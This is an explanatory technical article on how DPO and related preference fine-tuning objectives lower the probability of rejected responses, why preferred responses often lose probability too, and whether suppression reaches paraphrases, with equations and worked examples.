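# How preference fine-tuning suppresses rejected responses, and whether the effect spreads to paraphrases

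## What does it mean for preference fine-tuning to suppress a response?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a large language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark the better response in each pair, and train the model to favour it over the other. Most of the evidence on how this works concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers of open models still use DPO, as described in *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

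Preference fine-tuning is meant to make the rejected response, the one judged worse, less likely. A developer who rejects a false or harmful answer usually wants the model to stop giving that answer in any wording. Whether training achieves this depends on how the model assigns probability to text and on which quantities the training loss contains.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

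A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

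If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one, so if one token's probability falls, at least one other's must rise.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of fractions are inconveniently small, so researchers work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_k$ for its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before that, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The log-probability of the response is then

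$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values nearer zero mean more likely text. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked ordinary responses through the training of small open models and recorded averages of roughly −100 to −240. A log-probability of −140 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹. Any particular paragraph, good or bad, is very improbable because the model could have written so many others. Changes in log-probability are more informative than the values themselves. A fall of 10 means a response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

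### From imitation to preference pairs

Before preference training, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers gather prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-probability of each response, token by token. The loss is the negative of the sum above. SFT uses only examples to imitate, so developers have no direct way to mark an answer as one to avoid.

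A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. For the prompt "Do people use only 10% of their brains?", the preferred response might be "No, people use virtually all of the brain", and the rejected one "Yes, about 90% of the brain lies idle".

The older way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. The procedure works, but it involves several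 models and requires sampling new responses throughout training.

### The DPO loss

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, and use the fact that its best possible solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

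Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the language model and its frozen copy. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since preference training began:

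$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of preference pairs in it, so the loss is an average over pairs.
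- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ are the changes for the two responses. Multiplied by $\beta$, each is that response's implicit reward.

The margin is the change for the preferred response minus the change for the rejected one. The loss for a pair falls as its margin grows. With a smaller $\beta$, the margin has to become wider before the loss levels off. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

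Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −140 and the rejected one −130, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the trained model is identical to the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. Training then lowers the preferred response to −150 and the rejected one to −170. The changes are −10 and −40, so the margin is 30 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 30) = -\log 0.953$, or about 0.049. The DPO loss has fallen sharply, even though the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

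Other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Preferred response (change) | Rejected response (change) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −140 (0) | −130 (0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −150 (−10) | −170 (−40) | 30 | 0.049 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −130 (+10) | −150 (−20) | 30 | 0.049 |
| Both rise | −100 (+40) | −120 (+10) | 30 | 0.049 |

The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can keep falling while the preferred response loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. A less familiar point, shown in the last row of the table, is that a low loss does not guarantee that the rejected response has become less likely. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which describes a system for writing long research reports, gives a final DPO loss of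 0.024 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. A single pair with that loss would have a margin of about 37, but researchers would have to record the two log-probabilities separately to find out how much of the margin came from pushing the rejected response down.

### Where the responses come from

The loss can be computed on any two responses, whether a model or a person wrote them. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy data come from other models or people.

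*OffSeeker* (2026), on training research agents, uses on-policy pairs. Its developers sampled several attempts at each task from their SFT model, paired the two best with the two worst, and used the same SFT model as the frozen reference. The Instella-MoE developers used off-policy pairs, with preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that learning depends on the difference in quality within a pair. *Deep-Reporter* combines the two approaches, taking preferred examples from a human-curated collection and rejected ones from the model itself.

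The boundary between on-policy and off-policy training is loose. Fully on-policy training would need new samples and new judgements at every step, which is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which developers generate one batch from the model before training starts and mix it with existing off-policy pairs. That batch becomes less on-policy as the model changes.

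The source of the preference data affects suppression mainly because it determines how probable the responses are before training. Ren and Sutherland observe that responses written by someone else are probably already unlikely under the model, whereas the model's own samples tend to be more likely. Much of off-policy training may therefore consist of lowering the probability of text that the model would hardly ever have written. Rafailov and colleagues had a related concern about the reference model. When the model that produced the pairs was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their own on the preferred responses to bring the reference closer to the data.

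It is unsettled whether on-policy or off-policy data produces the better model. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline when trained on another model's responses, and on-policy training did clearly better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports opposite results for different models. It measures how often a judge preferred a model's answers to reference answers, with a correction for length. One round of on-policy training raised this rate by 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while off-policy training raised it by 3.1. For Zephyr-7B, the gains were 5.6 points with on-policy training and 12.7 with off-policy training. All of these scores measure overall quality, and a model can improve on them whether or not its rejected responses have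 become much less likely.

### What "suppressed" can mean

Preference fine-tuning suppresses a response when it makes the model less likely to give that response than it was before the training. The "response" can be one exact string or a whole kind of answer. People also use "suppression" for something stronger, the loss of an ability.

The log-probability of an exact string is the easiest of these to measure, and it is the quantity in the DPO loss. But a response with a log-probability of −130 is already too unlikely to appear in a reasonable number of samples, so lowering it to −170 may not change anything a user would notice.

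What users meet is the rate at which a kind of answer appears in sampled text. If $B$ is the set of all responses that endorse the 10% myth, the rate for a given prompt is

$$\Pr(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The rejected response is one member of an enormous set of responses. Nobody can compute the set's total probability directly, so researchers sample responses and have a person or another model classify them. Razin and colleagues did this for refusals. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The refusal rate counts refusals in any wording, so they could detect this failure even though the loss was decreasing.

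Losing the underlying ability goes further than suppressing a response, and is often unwanted. Rafailov and colleagues explain that a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, even though it should not write them. Likewise, a model should know of a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers. On this view, preference training selects among things a model can do and need not erase any of them. A model that has stopped endorsing the 10% myth should still be able to explain it. Low rates of a behaviour on ordinary prompts cannot show whether the ability is gone, because a model that kept the ability but rarely used it would produce the same rates. Researchers have to look for the behaviour in other ways, such as using unusual prompts, training the model further or examining the network's internals.

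### The neighbours of a rejected response

A preference pair names one string after one prompt. Around it lie other texts that a developer may hope to suppress at the same time, and they differ in what has changed:

| Neighbour | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the rejected response | The wording of the answer | "That's right, people leave nine-tenths of the brain unused." |
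| Reworded prompt | The wording of the question | "How much of the brain does a person actually use?" |
| Another instance of the behaviour | The topic or the language | Agreeing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, or endorsing the 10% myth in French |

The practical effect of suppressing a string depends on what happens to its paraphrases, which belong to the same set $B$ as the rejected response under the same prompt. If the rejected string becomes less likely and the probabilities of its paraphrases don't change, the rate of the behaviour hardly changes. If the paraphrases gain the probability that the rejected string loses, the model gives the same bad answer in other words. With a reworded prompt, the response may be identical to the rejected one, and the open question is whether the model treats the new prompt like the old one. Another instance of the behaviour may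 share neither wording nor subject with the training pair, so suppressing it requires training to affect something general, such as a tendency to agree with popular misconceptions.

None of these neighbours appears in the DPO loss unless a developer adds it to the dataset in a pair of its own. Training can still change their probabilities, because the model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every response, so an update that lowers one also changes others. The direction and size of this side effect can't be derived from the loss, so they have to be measured. Ren and Sutherland directly tested the first kind of neighbour by having ChatGPT rephrase preferred and rejected responses and tracking the log-probabilities of the rephrasings during training.

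Rafailov and colleagues reported much less evidence on new prompts. They trained a model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the benefits of DPO carry over to unfamiliar text at least as well as those of the older method. However, the test measured the general quality of summaries and did not track rejected responses or similar ones. Rafailov and colleagues called the evidence initial and listed generalization among the questions for future work.

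## How does a training step push the rejected response down?

Training lowers the DPO loss through many small changes to the model's parameters. For each batch of preference pairs, the training software computes the gradient of the loss. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The software then moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient. The DPO gradient can be derived by hand, and its terms show what pushes the rejected response down and what limits that push.

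### The gradient of the DPO loss

Take a single preference pair and write $m$ for its margin, $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$. The loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so the loss changes with the margin at the rate $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The margin contains four log-probabilities, but two of them belong to the frozen reference model and don't depend on $\theta$. Only the trained model's two log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

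$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the two gradients in the brackets, a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)$. Adding $g_w$ moves them in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response fastest, and subtracting $g_l$ moves them in the direction that lowers the log-probability of the rejected response fastest. Both gradients are multiplied by the same factor, $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$.

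That weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$ apart from the constant $\beta$, depends on how well the model already separates the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 30, as in the earlier example, it is 0.047, so the push is about a tenth as strong. If the model favours the wrong response and the margin is −30, the weight is 0.953. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as a measure of how wrongly the implicit rewards order the pair. (Their appendix prints it with the sign reversed, which would concentrate training on pairs already in the right order. The formula in their main text is correct.)

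The reference model affects the step only through this weight, so it helps determine how hard the step pushes on a pair, but not the direction. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) points out that when the margin is wide, the weight is close to zero, however improbable the two responses have become. If the preferred response lost probability while the margin was growing, later steps on that pair do little to restore it.

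### Pushing without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline without the weight, which maximized the log-probability of the preferred response and minimized that of the rejected one, with an optional fixed coefficient on the second term. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attributed this to minimizing the rejected response's likelihood without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant push can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected response less likely, whatever happens to other text.

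They called this baseline "unlikelihood", after an older method with a different loss. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) developed that method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models repeating themselves, without using human preferences. When their standard model always wrote its most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ to ordinary training, where $p$ is the probability of an unwanted token. In one version, the unwanted tokens were those already in the context. In another, they were tokens in a repeated phrase in the model's own output.

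The two losses differ most when the unwanted text is already unlikely. Under the penalty of Welleck and colleagues, the downward push on $\log p$ has strength $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 when a token's probability is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.01. Minimizing $\log p$ directly gives a push of strength 1 in both cases. The DPO weight also shrinks, but it does so as the margin grows, regardless of how rare the rejected response is. If the margin is small, a rejected response that the model would almost never have written, as can happen with off-policy data, still receives a substantial push.

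### How the two log-probabilities move

Although DPO gives the two pushes equal weight, the responses needn't move by equal amounts or even in opposite directions. Both pushes act on the same parameters, so each affects both responses. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) named this effect gradient entanglement and calculated its size for DPO and a wider family of losses. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) restated the result to also cover losses with a separate term for each response.

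Chen and colleagues begin with the chain rule. If a loss depends on the model only through the log-probabilities of the two responses, a step of gradient descent on one pair always has the form

$$\delta\theta = \eta\,(d_w\, g_w - d_l\, g_l)$$

Here $d_w$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the preferred log-probability rises, and $d_l$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the rejected log-probability. Chen and colleagues call $d_w$ and $d_l$ incentives and the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ scores, so the formula is called the incentive-score decomposition. For a given model and pair, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the same under every such loss, so designing a new one changes only the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$.

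To find how far a small step moves a log-probability, take the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Writing $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ for the changes in the preferred and rejected log-probabilities,

$$\delta_w \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\delta_l \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - d_l \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

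The symbol $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of a gradient. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

In the first equation, $d_w \lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is the direct upward push on the preferred response. The other term is a side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it lowers the preferred response too when the gradients point in similar directions. The second equation has the reverse effect, where pushing the preferred response up also raises the rejected one. Chen and colleagues find that the cosine between the gradients is typically positive in fine-tuning, for reasons given in the next section.

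The same calculation works for any third response with gradient $g$, such as a paraphrase of the rejected one. Its log-probability changes by about $\eta\,(d_w \langle g, g_w\rangle - d_l \langle g, g_l\rangle)$. The paraphrase therefore becomes less likely if its gradient's overlap with $g_l$, weighted by $d_l$, is larger than its overlap with $g_w$, weighted by $d_w$.

### A worked example

Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Leave out the learning rate, which scales every change equally, and set both weights to 1, since DPO weights the two responses equally:

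- The preferred response moves by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.
- The rejected response moves by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4.
- The margin grows by −0.6 − (−2.4) = 1.8.

The step has lowered the DPO loss, but it has also made the preferred response less likely. When both gradients have weight $d$, the margin grows by $\eta d\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative. A small enough DPO step on a pair therefore cannot narrow that pair's margin, whether each response becomes more or less likely.

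If we halve the weight on the rejected response, the preferred response moves by 1 − 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.2 and the rejected one by 1.6 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.4. Both now move in the intended directions, but the margin grows by only 0.6 and the rejected response falls a sixth as much as before. Larger steps, or more of them, could make up the difference.

The workable range of weights follows from the signs of the two changes. The preferred response holds steady or rises if $d_w \ge 1.6\,d_l$, which means that $d_l/d_w$ is at most 1/1.6, or 0.625. The rejected response holds steady or falls if $1.6\,d_w \le 4\,d_l$, which means that $d_l/d_w$ is at least 0.4. The weight on the rejected response must therefore be between 0.4 and 0.625 times the weight on the preferred one. Outside that range the margin can still grow, but in less desirable ways:

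| How the margin grows | Ratio $d_l/d_w$ | Example ratio | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise, the preferred response faster | 0.25 to 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Only the rejected response falls | 0.4 to 0.625 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Both fall, the rejected response faster | above 0.625 | 1 | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |

Below a ratio of 0.25, the rejected response would gain more than the preferred one and the margin would shrink.

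Chen and colleagues call the workable range the disentanglement band. When the cosine $\rho$ is positive, the band is

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_l}{d_w} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

They state the range for the inverse ratio, $d_w/d_l$, which gives 1.6 to 2.5 in this example. The relative lengths of the gradients determine where the range lies, and the cosine determines its width. If the cosine were 0.95, the range would narrow to about 0.475 to 0.526. If it were zero or negative, any positive weights would work. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is the ratio of the two lengths, here 0.5. Chen and colleagues' remedy adjusts the weights toward this point during training.

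DPO always weights the two gradients equally. Yuan and colleagues showed that a step then avoids lowering the preferred response or raising the rejected one only if the gradients' inner product is no larger than the smaller of their squared lengths. For gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the cosine would have to be 0.5 or less. If the preferred response's gradient had length 2, the rejected response's had length 1, and the cosine were 0.8, the step would raise the preferred response by 2.4 and the rejected one by 0.6. When Yuan and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, they observed both joint rises and joint falls. The rejected response often had the longer gradient, which favours a joint fall.

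### How other objectives set the weights

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to DPO. Three widely discussed ones are identity preference optimization (IPO), simple preference optimization (SimPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). Chen and colleagues derive these weights for them:

| Objective | Weight on the preferred response | Weight on the rejected response | Ratio $d_l/d_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
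| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 1 |
| IPO | $2(\lambda - m)$ | $2(\lambda - m)$ | 1 |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{n_w}\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | $\frac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - \bar m)$ | $n_w/n_l$ |
| KTO (simplified) | $\lambda_w\,\sigma'(\Delta(y_w))$ | $\lambda_l\,\sigma'(\Delta(y_l))$ | varies during training |

Here $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. SimPO's margin $\bar m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities per token, and it uses no reference model. Developers choose $\lambda$, $\gamma$, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma'$.

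The IPO loss is the squared distance between the margin and a target, $\lambda$. Its weights shrink steadily as the margin approaches the target, reach zero there, and change sign beyond it, so a step on a pair that has overshot narrows the margin again. DPO's weight also shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. IPO has the same ratio of 1 as DPO, and in the worked example it would lower the probability of both responses until the margin reached the target. Yuan and colleagues note that a common software implementation of IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, which brings the response lengths into the ratio, as in SimPO.

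SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the longer response gets less weight. If the rejected response has 200 tokens and the preferred one has 100, the ratio of the rejected response's weight to the preferred one's is 0.5, in the middle of the example's band. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is 2 and both responses become less likely. Dividing by length helps when the longer response also has the larger gradient. It plausibly does, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, but token count is only a rough guide to the gradient's size.

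KTO scores each response separately, so neither weight depends on the other response. The table's formulas omit the full method's $\beta$ and adjustable reference point. At the start of training, the ratio of the rejected response's weight to the preferred one's is $\lambda_l/\lambda_w$, which developers tune for each task. Yuan and colleagues conclude that no general prediction is possible. The slope $\sigma'$ is greatest at zero, where it equals 0.25. In the simplified form, it drops to about 0.045 once a response's log-probability has moved by 3 in either direction. The push on a rejected response therefore fades as that response becomes less likely, even if the preferred one hasn't moved. The upward push on a preferred response also fades if that response has become much less likely, which is when the push would be most useful.

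### Do the equations match real training?

The equations describe a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, but Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 32 pairs with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. They present the analysis as a way to work out which direction each response moves and do not claim it predicts exact trajectories.

The observed directions mostly agree with it. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses, and IPO and SimPO lowered the per-token average log-probabilities of both. SPPO, which puts more weight on the preferred response, raised that response's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's. Too much weight on the preferred response can make both responses more likely, as happened with CPO, which adds a constant to that weight. In Chen and colleagues'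 runs, CPO often reached or passed the edge of the band, even though the cosine between the gradients was small and the band therefore wide.

Chen and colleagues also tested objectives that, like KTO, have separate terms for the two responses. DIL-BCE stayed well inside the band and lowered the rejected response without steadily lowering the preferred one. DDRO could leave the band when they trained Pythia-2.8B, and the intended pattern then did not appear. Separate terms allow more ways to balance the two pushes, but the right balance still depends on the gradients of the particular model and pair.

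## Why does the preferred response often become less likely too?

A DPO step makes the preferred response less likely when that response's gradient overlaps too much with the rejected response's gradient, and this happens in many training runs. For example, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs about helpful and harmless behaviour. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9.

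In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that DPO also lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses in held-out test data. The decline can start after an initial rise. In one run on a model that handles images and text, *ACPO* (2026) shows the implicit reward of preferred responses rising briefly and then falling to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to about −25. The reward of the preferred responses therefore lost part of its early gain but ended above its starting point of zero.

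Razin and colleagues have studied the causes of this likelihood displacement most thoroughly. They argue that it happens because the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are similar.

### Earlier explanations

Researchers had already proposed several causes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, pointed to limited model capacity and many training samples. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, blamed pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, in a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, suggested that the initial supervised fine-tuning was the cause. If that stage has already made the preferred responses unusually likely, their likelihood can fall a long way.

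*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger argument, on which DPO must lower the preferred response. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is never negative. If we average the change in log-probability over responses sampled from the reference model, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

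Any change to the model therefore makes text sampled from the reference model less likely on average. This inequality applies to preferred responses only if they are a representative sample of what the reference model writes. Choosing the better of two samples makes them unrepresentative, and responses from other models or people may not have been representative to begin with. Training on some datasets does make preferred responses more likely, as described below.

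### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested the other explanations by removing the supposed causes. They trained on a single randomly chosen prompt in each run, with one-token responses. Each prompt presented a statement from a dataset about whether the ends justify the means and asked the model whether it would say it. After brief supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1. They discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so that unstable training could not explain the results.

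| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable gains, same meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of No | Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No | yes, Yeah |
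| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space, but each is a separate token. Tokens with a different meaning became notably more likely only when the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

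Each of these figures is the largest fall between any two training steps, averaged over runs. The preferred token had sometimes risen first, so a large fall does not mean it ended less probable than it began. On OLMo-1B, training to prefer No over Never had raised Yes by 0.40 on average after 5 steps. By step 25, Yes was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run, and a lower-case "no" with a space in front, which most users would read as the preferred answer, had gained 0.90. On Gemma-2B, the preferred No was 0.84 more probable after 100 steps than at the start, so the fall in the table was temporary. The formal definition of likelihood displacement compares the model before and after training, so the Gemma-2B runs do not meet it.

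The experiment shows that a preferred response can lose probability even when model capacity isn't limited and supervised fine-tuning is skipped. With 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B has ample capacity for one prompt, yet the preferred Yes lost nearly all its probability to variants of Yes. When the experimenters skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the same model to prefer Sure over Yes, the probability of Sure fell from 0.99 to almost zero. IPO also produced the effect on OLMo-1B, where No fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but on Gemma-2B it lowered the preferred tokens by only 0.01 to 0.03.

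### How preferring No to Never can raise Yes

The cause is in the last step of the model's computation. By then the model has turned the prompt and any text written so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers $h$. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding $u_t$, a list of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle u_t, h\rangle$. Every logit is computed from the same $h$, so changing $h$ changes all of them.

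To widen the margin between No and Never, training moves the hidden state in the direction $u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Never}}$. Consider a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional unembeddings, and hold the unembeddings fixed so that only the hidden state moves. The direction is (1, 0.2) − (1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 0.2). One step of size 1 along it has these effects:

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Change in logit | New probability |
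|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.2) | 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.30 |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | 0.1 | −0.75 | 0.04 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.3) | 0.4 | +0.56 | 0.66 |

The step raised the log-probability of No relative to Never by 0.29, which lowers the loss. But Yes is now the most likely answer. We can think of the first coordinate as how negative a word is. Never is more negative than No, so the quickest way to favour No over Never is to make the hidden state less negative, which favours Yes most of all.

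Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token responses. Write $w$ and $l$ for the preferred and rejected tokens and $p_t$ for the current probability of token $t$. When the hidden state and the unembeddings both train in very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at a rate proportional to

$$U - (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\langle u_w, u_l\rangle - \sum_{t \ne w,\,l} p_t\,\langle u_t, u_w - u_l\rangle$$

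$$U = (1-p_w)\lVert u_w\rVert^2 + p_l\lVert u_l\rVert^2 + (1-p_w+p_l)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

- $U$ is an upward push, which is never negative.
- The term with $\langle u_w, u_l\rangle$ pulls the preferred token down when its unembedding points in a similar direction to the rejected token's.
- The sum pulls it down when other likely tokens lie in the direction of $u_w - u_l$ and take probability from it.

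In the example, the parts of $U$ that don't involve $h$ come to 0.745. The similarity between No and Never subtracts 0.9 and competition from Yes subtracts another 0.224, so the log-probability of No starts to fall at a rate of 0.379.

Which other tokens gain most depends on the same direction, $u_w - u_l$. Apart from a term that is equal for all of them, token $t$ gains more when $\langle u_t, u_w - u_l\rangle$ is larger. If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, subtracting one unembedding from the other cancels much of what they have in common, and what remains can have little to do with the preferred token. For No and Never on Gemma-2B, the component of $u_w - u_l$ along the unembedding of No had a length of 0.16, and the perpendicular component had a length of 3.14. Since directions among unembeddings often correspond to meaning, this helps explain how probability can move to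 an unrelated or opposite word.

### Why shared parameters are needed

Suppose instead that training could adjust each token's logit independently. A step of size 1 would add 1 to the logit of No, subtract 1 from that of Never, and leave that of Yes unchanged. Starting from the same probabilities, the result would be about 0.76 for No, 0.02 for Never and 0.22 for Yes. The preferred token's probability could only rise, because no other token's logit would go up. So in the one-token case, displacement requires the tokens to share parameters.

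Razin and colleagues prove that if a model trains on a single pair with its hidden state fixed and only its unembeddings changing, the preferred token's probability never decreases. Ren and Sutherland suggest that preferred responses become less likely because of the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely output mostly raises the probability of the output that was already most likely. Their analysis also used a fixed hidden state, so the proof counts against their explanation.

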